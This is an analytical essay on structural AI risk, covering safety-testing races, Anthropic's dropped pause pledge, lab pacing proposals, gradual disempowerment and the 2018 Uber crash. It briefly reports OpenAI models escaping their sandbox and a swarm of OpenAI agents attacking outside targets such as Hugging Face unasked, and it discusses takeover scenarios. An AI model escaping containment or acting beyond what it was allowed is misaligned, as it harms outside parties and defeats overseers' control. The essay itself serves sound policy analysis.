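Suppose two AI firms are about to release models, and each can finish its safety tests first or skip them. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn 100 each before any damage. If only one skips the tests, it gets to market first and takes 30 of its rival's earnings. Each untested release also does expected damage of 20 to each firm and 60 to everyone else. Both firms are harmed because an incident would make customers wary of AI products in general.

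| | B finishes tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes tests** | A 100, B 100, outsiders 0 | A 50, B 110, outsiders −60 |
| **A skips tests** | A 110, B 50, outsiders −60 | A 60, B 60, outsiders −120 |

If B finishes its tests, A earns 110 by skipping and 100 by testing. If B skips, A earns 60 by skipping and 50 by testing. Either way A is 10 better off skipping, and so is B. They both skip and earn 60 each, although they could have earned 100 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If an untested model later misbehaves, that incident is an accident, but A and B skipped the tests deliberately.

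More rivals make the problem worse. An untested release costs the two firms 40 between them. Spread over ten firms, that is only 4 each, so a firm that skips testing gains 26 instead of 10. If all ten skip testing, each still loses 40 from the ten releases combined.

### Taxes, liability and shared rules

An outside authority can change the numbers. This table gives A's profit from testing and from skipping under four arrangements.

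| Arrangement | If B tests: A tests / A skips | If B skips: A tests / A skips |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 / 110 | 50 / 60 |
| Tax of 15 on an untested release | 100 / 95 | 50 / 45 |
| Liability for all harm to outsiders | 100 / 50 | 50 / 0 |
| Shared rule, fine of 50, half of breaches caught | 100 / 85 | 50 / 35 |

In each of the last three rows, A does better by testing, whatever B does. The tax only has to exceed 10, which is far less than the 60 of harm to outsiders. An agreement with no penalty leaves the payoffs as they are in the first row, so each firm gains 10 by breaking it.

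Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch only one breach in 20, the fine has to be above 200, which is more than either firm earns. Liability has a similar limit. The 60 might stand for a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs 60,000. A firm worth 1,000 can pay at most 1,000, so its expected liability is 1 and skipping the tests is still profitable. For rare disasters, someone therefore has to check before the release.

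Firms can sometimes keep an agreement going by themselves if they face the same choice every year. A firm that skips testing gains 10 in the first year, but if its rival responds by skipping from then on, it loses 40 in every later year. Testing is the better choice as long as the firm values next year's profit at more than a fifth of this year's. This works only if each firm can see what the other did and they keep competing in later years, which a developer doesn't expect if it believes that the first company to build self-improving AI will win for good.

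One firm's restraint is enough when no rival can follow it into the market, or when restraint doesn't cost much. If customers care about testing and an early release wins only 15 of the rival's business, skipping tests loses money, so each firm tests out of self-interest. In the first table, even unprofitable restraint by one firm cuts the harm to outsiders from 120 to 60. It would achieve nothing if one untested model could do all the damage, and it could increase the harm if customers moved to a more careless firm.

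### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

That last possibility is central to Anthropic's defence of a change it made to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company, which develops the Claude models, had committed in the original September 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment.

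If one developer paused while others went ahead, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties that together undermined the old policy:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models are available.
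- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the stricter safeguards may be impossible for one company. The announcement cites a RAND report which judged that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

The prisoner's dilemma explains only part of this. Ambiguous tests would trouble even a company with no rivals. But under the old policy, the impossible safeguards were a reason to pause. They become a reason to drop the policy only if the company would lose a lot by pausing, and it would because of competition. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation.

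The company's record includes a case where acting alone worked. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first such policy. Restraint seems to have required little sacrifice in this case, so it is weak evidence about what happens when restraint makes a company fall behind its competitors.

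In place of the old promise, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. A promise to pause reassures rivals and governments only if it holds when pausing hurts the company that made it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses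 had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to get loose, and critics can fairly say that the old policy was useful because it bound Anthropic in the same way.

Whether the change was right depends heavily on what rivals do when a careful firm pauses. Suppose a careful firm causes 40 units of expected harm and a careless one causes 80 while they share a market. If the careful firm pauses and the careless one takes over its customers, total harm might rise from 120 to 160. But if the careless firm was hurrying mainly because of its rival, it might now slow down, and total harm might fall to 100. Anthropic's argument depends on something close to the first case. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, concedes part of the second in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

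A company that won't pause alone can still promise to pause if named rivals do too. It loses little if they refuse, and the promise gives them a reason to agree. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", though the company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. A conditional promise still requires some way to tell whether the rivals have paused.

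### A summer of petitions and pauses

By July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the field's three best-known chief executives, had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

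Within three weeks, OpenAI did pause its frontier training, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after another escape (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

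So the claim that nobody can stop alone is too strong. But the pauses fit the table reasonably well, because an escaped agent embarrasses the company that built it and may cost it money, so the company loses more than it gains by carrying on. It is much less clear whether a company would pause over a harm that fell almost entirely on other people.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed a plan with steps sorted by how many parties each one needs. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do. The second needs companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support, presumably because agreements between rivals to hold back a product can violate competition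 law. The third needs agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Karpf agrees that there is a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit introduced while one company leads may help it stay ahead. That is a good reason for somebody other than the leading firms to set the limit, though not a reason to reject it. Competition also benefits outsiders. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

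### A common limit, and how to measure it

In that text, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Laboratories could loosen the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

The suggested yardstick came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, so it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally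 likely tokens. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 130 on the same 100 words, the one that splits them into 130 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0 and the one that splits them into 200 has a loss per token of 0.65, although both predict the text equally well. Labs could mostly fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text.

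A harder problem is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity, a measure derived from loss, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A cap on loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If leading laboratories are similar, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that they are.

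Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate them. Because loss is a proxy for capability, a limit on it could also encourage laboratories to add capability in ways it doesn't measure, much as publishers learned to write to attract comments.

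The exchange was encouraging in one respect, because each company gave up a little secrecy and saw the other do the same, which is how cooperation in a repeated game usually starts. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and 12 days later Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent.

A limit also needs enforcement. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. As it stands, the proposal belongs in the first row of the second table. Amodei provides some of the missing detail by outlining legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. Such a law could change the numbers for American companies, but not for laboratories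 abroad. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### From competition to catastrophe

Most races to the bottom end in injuries, pollution or shoddy products, and societies recover. Three groups of researchers have described how similar pressures might do permanent damage.

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale AI risks into six types by who is responsible, whether those people act together, and whether they intend the harm. Two types are close to accidents, where a system has a bigger or worse effect than its makers expected. Two are misuse, by criminals and by states. The other two are wilful indifference, where a company knowingly lets harm happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, and harm from AI with so many creators that nobody in particular is accountable.

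In their story illustrating the last type, companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. Firms with fewer people make decisions faster and win business. Eventually automated companies trade mostly with one another, in a web too complex for regulators to follow. These companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

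The first steps in the story are easy to believe, because companies ordinarily automate jobs when that is cheaper. The final steps have no real precedent. Governments already ration water and control land use, and they would have to fail at both for years while their citizens went thirsty. Critch and Russell offer the story to show that such an outcome is possible, but a story can't establish how likely it is.

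*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which one event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, job losses and weaker rights each do limited damage but make society less able to absorb shocks. A shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a large attack on power grids, then sets off a collapse.

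This argument holds only if the harms accumulate faster than people repair them, make one another worse, and weaken the same defences. There is good evidence that many of the individual harms occur. The 2008 financial crisis is a fair precedent for harms interacting in this way, because losses on American mortgages spread through banks that had each taken risks that looked sensible on their own, but the world recovered from it. Researchers could partly measure whether AI harms are now accumulating faster than repairs, for example by tracking how long hospitals and utilities take to recover from attacks. Without such measurements, the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

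*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and support.
2. AI comes to do much of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Organisations that keep people in these roles lose out to those that don't.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that don't need workers gain political weight, and governments that don't need workers' taxes have less reason to restrain those companies.
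5. By the time the loss is obvious, people no longer have enough influence to reverse it.

Making each AI system loyal to its owner wouldn't prevent this, because a perfectly loyal adviser to firm A in the first payoff table would recommend skipping the tests. But capable advisers might help the two firms negotiate and monitor an agreement, so better AI could make some of these dilemmas easier to resolve.

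Evidence on the first step comes from countries that get much of their revenue from oil and so depend less on taxing their people. Ross (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic, but Haber and Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. People's economic usefulness therefore seems to matter less where strong institutions already exist.

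The second step is well under way in AI research, where, according to Amodei, models increasingly help to build their successors, but it is less advanced in most other work. The third step is the prisoner's dilemma again. Anthropic's February decision is a modest example, since the company wanted to keep a restraint but found the disadvantage of keeping it alone too great. The fourth step has some support in how lobbying already works. The fifth has the least support, because voters would keep the legal power to tax automated companies for a long time after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that voters either don't use that power or find that governments no longer respond to them.

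### Nuclear weapons and the fear of striking second

In a nuclear crisis, changed incentives could lead to catastrophe in far fewer steps. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of AI that finds hidden missiles and submarines. Simple arithmetic shows why such AI would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly.

Suppose a state in a crisis thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. Being struck first would do it 100 units of damage. Striking first would lead to 80, because enough of the rival's missiles would survive to retaliate. Waiting does no damage if no attack comes, so the expected damage from waiting is 100*p*, and the state does better by striking first only if *p* is above 80%.

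Now suppose AI lets the state locate most of the rival's missiles. A first strike would destroy them, so the loss from retaliation would fall from 80 to 30 and the threshold would drop to 30%. If the rival has the same technology, its threshold drops too. Each side knows that the other's threshold has dropped, which raises *p* for both. Both states are now less safe, although neither government has become more aggressive.

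This can happen only if the technology finds most of the weapons, or leaders believe that it does. RAND researchers Geist and Lohn (2018) stressed the importance of belief, since a state that wrongly thinks its missiles are exposed has the same reason to act early. Submarines remain hard to track, and states can respond with decoys, mobile launchers or more warheads, although more warheads may frighten the other side. Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. If it shows that a rival's forces are staying in their bases, *p* falls, perhaps by more than the threshold does. It is uncertain whether the overall risk rises or falls, but the stakes are high enough that even a small increase would matter.

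### Do institutions adapt in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Slow adoption gives laws and habits time to adapt.

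They also answer the payoff table directly, arguing that races to the bottom on safety are very common and that regulators know how to end them. Their examples include garment factories, meatpacking, mining, aviation and steamboats. Companies in each industry could push the cost of poor safety onto others, and the race stopped when regulation made them pay. They note that the cautious company did better in self-driving cars. Uber sold its programme after the 2018 death, and Cruise's owner stopped funding its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo is still expanding.

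These examples are good evidence that a prisoner's dilemma between companies isn't permanent, but they also show that a remedy can take decades. Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811, and Congress didn't pass an effective safety law until 1852, after many boilers had exploded. New York acted much faster after the Triangle garment factory fire killed 146 people in 1911. In both cases the deaths were sudden, visible and easy to trace to their cause. The harms in Australia's welfare system were visible too, yet the government didn't stop them until five years after the first legal warning. A slow loss of political influence would be much harder to see than a boiler explosion or a factory fire.

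Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the danger arises inside a laboratory. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast may well be wrong, but the incident didn't depend on any hospital or bank adopting the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger when control is lost gradually, because companies and governments have to hand over many jobs to AI before people lose control of anything important, though the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to act.

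Most of their examples of successful regulation are also domestic, and they explicitly exclude military AI. When states compete, there is no government above them to impose the tax or the fine. The best precedent for solving that problem may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Cheating was also detectable. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists measured the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

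An agreement on AI could copy the trade restrictions, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and inspectors could track where the chips go. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Laboratories keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, so chip counts become a less reliable measure each year of what a laboratory can build. A chemical company could also sell a safer refrigerant that cooled just as well, but a state that fears its rival's AI wants the capability itself.

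## Is structural risk a separate category?

Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or accident, such as when a laboratory skips safety tests because its rival does, or an agency keeps demanding false debts because they bring in money. Researchers disagree about whether such cases need a separate category. Some would put most extreme AI risk in it, while others think dividing harms by intention works well enough. Others treat structure as a way of looking at the causes of any harm. Still others would call all of these cases misalignment, because somebody gave the system the wrong objective. Much of this disagreement can be tested on a fatal crash in 2018.

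### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

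| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
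| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in case of a false alarm. The car would then brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within set limits on how strongly it braked and how quickly the braking built up. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently. The limits probably mattered more than the delay. Even without the delay, braking within them would have slowed the car only from 43 to about 35 mph before it reached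 the pedestrian.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted automatic emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

### Why the brakes were off

Accounts of Uber's motive differ, partly because they tend to treat the limits on Uber's own braking system and the decision about Volvo's brake as one choice. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and that the car's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering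 cutting the self-driving unit.

A 2018 investigation by Business Insider, based on internal documents and seven current and former employees, gives some support to both accounts. In November 2017 a product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said this was for safety, because a sudden stop could cause a crash if the operator didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. The concern was real, as other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in 18 months.

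The timing and colleagues' testimony suggest but don't prove that the engineers were trying to make the ride smoother. The evidence about Volvo's brake is stronger. Nine months after the crash, Uber was testing again with that brake switched on, having changed its own radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. The technical obstacle had been real, but Uber could have removed it earlier if it had been willing to wait.

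Supervision had weakened too. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the footage, even though those checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times before, and that night she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department, and *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that one of the unit's managers had raised concerns days before the crash.

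The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

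### A known side effect

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI, such as the risk of human extinction, is structural in the way that climate change is. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, so "misuse" is the wrong word. But many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain, and Krueger expects them to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation makes them take the harm to others into account. "Accident" is also wrong because it suggests that nobody saw the harm coming, and Krueger, replying to a critic, calls the harm a "known side-effect."

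Several people who replied don't hear the word "accident" that way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that a presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, says that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that without the structural framing, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

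The ordinary use of the word "accident" won't settle this question. The NTSB published its findings on the crash as a "Highway Accident Report", but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable.

The law has a finer scale. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, sets it out in five levels. Legal definitions vary between countries, and the examples here match the levels only roughly, except for the negligence verdict.

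| Level | What the person knew or wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A fraudster clones a voice |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Robodebt after January 2017 |
| Recklessness | Knew the harm might follow | Uber's road tests, if the warnings reached the people in charge |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow | Meta and YouTube, according to the Los Angeles jury |
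| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | A well-maintained brake fails without warning |

Krueger is right that misuse and accident, as he understands the words, cover only the top and bottom rows, and that most of the disputed cases fall in between. But every row describes somebody's state of mind, and none includes incentives or rivals. A company with no competitors and no budget pressure can also be reckless. The argument from known side effects therefore shows that "accident" is a poor label for these harms, but showing that they are structural requires a separate argument.

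### What the developers intended

Byrnes defends the split because it helps to have a word for the unintended case. When people first hear that AI might kill everyone, they assume that somebody will order it to, and they keep assuming this even after many explanations that the worry is about an AI whose makers never wanted that outcome. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, finds the concepts very natural, even if the terms aren't ideal, because the developers either intended the bad outcome or they didn't. He would count a would-be dictator losing control of an AI as an accident, since the dictator's plans made no difference to what happened, but it would be misuse by Matteucci and colleagues' definition.

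Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome or only that they knew it was likely. The welfare agency in the earlier example knows that most of the people it flags are honest, but it doesn't want to hurt them. Their losses are an accident if intending a harm means seeking it, and misuse if it means knowing about it, but neither description would help anyone fix the agency.

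Byrnes accepts part of this. He imagines two countries at war that each tell a highly capable AI to win, and the fighting wipes out humanity. Both AIs did what their generals asked, and he wouldn't necessarily call either side a bad actor. He agrees that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy for risks from such systems, but he regards cases of unclear intent as marginal. He is most concerned about an AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes, and he thinks the dichotomy works well for that scenario.

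Part of the dispute is therefore about which harms to expect. Dividing harms by intent is adequate for anyone who expects the worst harm to come from a system that escapes its makers' control. It is much less useful for welfare agencies, police forces and social media companies, where the operator typically knows about the harm but doesn't seek it.

### Causes that add up to more than 100%

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes structure mainly as a perspective, a way of asking which incentives made a harmful decision more likely. Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes, so the post argues that if structure is only a perspective, it is meaningless to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. That counts against Krueger's "large majority" claim. The post suggests asking instead how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other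 measures.

The Uber crash shows why a harm can't be divided proportionally among its causes. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. In most of Volvo's simulations, the car's own braking system avoided her. Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and stopped in time. Any one of these three changes would probably have saved her life. If each cause is assigned the share of the death that removing it would have prevented, the shares add up to well over 100%, so no calculation can show that the crash was "mostly" due to one of them.

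The post's author also argues in a later comment that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that sorting risks by which was "mostly" to blame adds confusion. For example, there is no need to give Uber's crash a single label. Nobody at Uber wished Herzberg harm, but its managers had no safety training, and some of its staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

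The most accurate description of these harms is probably that each has several causes. That description is less useful to a regulator who can fund only one reform, because it doesn't identify which cause is easiest to remove or which will produce the next harm.

### Changing one actor

The test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose, whether a risk would remain if one agent behaved differently, is more definite. If the expected harm is H, and it falls to H₁ when one agent changes, that agent controls a share of the risk equal to

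(H − H₁) / H.

In the earlier payoff table, if one firm tests and its rival doesn't, the harm to outsiders is half what it would be if neither tested, so one firm controls half the risk. With ten such firms, one firm's testing would remove only a tenth of the harm. Under this criterion, being structural is a matter of degree, and the same decision becomes more structural as more firms can make it.

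The answer also depends on who counts as one agent. If Uber had replaced a single engineer, the next one would have faced the same demonstration, deadlines and unfinished software, and the risk might hardly have changed, so it was largely structural for an engineer. If the company as a whole had decided to keep Volvo's automatic braking on, Herzberg would probably have lived, so the risk wasn't structural for the company.

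The result changes again if the question is about the risk to pedestrians from self-driving tests in general, because Uber's withdrawal would have left other developers testing under the same rules. By late 2019, 62 developers had permits to test in California, but only 16 companies had sent the federal regulator a voluntary safety report. Arizona did not ask companies for a safety plan if they kept an operator in the car.

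Robodebt followed a similar pattern. Replacing one compliance officer would have changed nothing, but the Australian government could have ended the scheme with a single decision, and eventually it did. A claim that a risk is structural is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the risk and for whom it is structural.

### The wrong objective

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses social media feeds built to maximise clicks as an example of machines pursuing a badly chosen objective. On this view, Facebook's weight on comments and the cleaning robot's reward for seeing no mess are the same mistake, and both are alignment problems. This view fits engagement ranking well because the weights are an objective that engineers can rewrite.

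An objective can be wrong for one party and right for another. Many researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. By that standard, Facebook's feed was fairly well aligned with the company in 2020, when managers would not launch an improvement that materially reduced the interactions they were measuring. Calling the feed misaligned means judging it by what users or the public want. By that standard the company was misaligned too, and better training methods can't do much about that.

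In a comment on Krueger's post, David Johnston writes that a solution to the alignment problem seems to deal with accidents but not with structural risk. Reducing structural risk requires people to find out which actions are dangerous and stop others from taking them. Finding new ways to make AI do impressive things safely matters less.

The misalignment view only partly fits the Uber crash. The software mistook Herzberg for a bicycle because of an ordinary recognition failure, not because of its objective. The braking limits fit the view better, because they set a trade-off between false alarms and missed emergencies, much as a fraud threshold does. Uber bore the consequences of false alarms, which were jerky rides and some rear-end collisions, while pedestrians bore most of the harm from missed emergencies. A company in that position will tend to tolerate too many misses, even if its engineers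 sincerely care about safety.

### Systems that did not work

Structural harm, as Matteucci and colleagues define it, comes from systems that work as intended. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues warn against assuming that a system works, and argue that debates about AI ethics often skip this question. They describe reported failures that include systems built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face, as well as engineering faults, breakdowns after deployment, and sellers who exaggerated what their products could do.

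Their criticism applies to several of the cases here, because "as specified" can mean either that the software followed its design or that it did the job people wanted done. Robodebt's software mostly followed its design but was bad at finding real debts. The crime predictions for Plainfield almost never came true. On the night Herzberg died, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure and handled the brakes exactly as designed, but it could not recognise a person crossing the road.

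Structural harms can come from broken systems as well as from ones that work well. The practical test for an accident is whether the operator stops using the system after seeing the results, and an operator can easily keep a broken system running if other people suffer from its faults.

Raji and colleagues also point to remedies that are easier than reforming an institution, such as consumer protection law, product liability and fraud claims against sellers. A city that made a vendor prove its hit rate before signing a contract might never have to think about feedback loops. It makes sense to ask first whether a system works, but asking won't reveal every harm. Facebook's ranking was good at slowing the decline in comments, so it would have passed a test of whether it did its job.

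### Who is responsible

Philosophers have discussed Shah's worry, that calling a harm "structural" excuses everyone involved, for decades. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum describes the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to find anyone whose decision caused a given harm. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 because of a combination of software errors, missing safeguards and poor responses to earlier reports. Nissenbaum argues that difficulty in tracing responsibility doesn't show that nobody is responsible. She recommends clearer standards of care and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness.

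Many people contributed to the Tempe crash as well. Engineers designed software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, managers removed the second operator, supervisors didn't watch the videos, and Arizona let companies test without an approval process. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had broken a clear rule, so the charge was not unfair in itself. But of all these people, she had the least power to change how Uber tested its cars, and the NTSB had found that people are generally very poor at the monitoring she was supposed to do.

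Iris Marion Young goes further in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), arguing that some injustices involve no wrongdoing. She tells the story of Sandy, a mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find anywhere affordable near her job, spends her savings on a car to commute, and then can't pay the deposit on a new flat. The landlords and agents she meets follow the rules and mostly treat her decently, but she still faces homelessness. Young thinks blame is inappropriate here. She argues instead that everyone who takes part in the housing market shares a forward-looking responsibility to help change it, and that people with more power or more to gain bear more of that responsibility.

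Young still blames people who have done identifiable wrong, so her account doesn't excuse everyone in these cases. A publisher that wrote angrier headlines because Facebook's feed rewarded them is in roughly the same position as Sandy's landlords. But the officials who left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal after their own lawyers had warned about it can be blamed in the ordinary way.

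Even when a harm has a structural origin, someone may be to blame for how long it lasted. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that people who keep failing to take up a forward-looking responsibility eventually deserve blame for that failure. This seems right, and it applies to harms that start without anyone at fault. In January 2018, Facebook could reasonably say that it didn't know what its new weights would do. By 2020 its own data scientists had told it, so that excuse was much weaker.

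### Where the label changes the remedy

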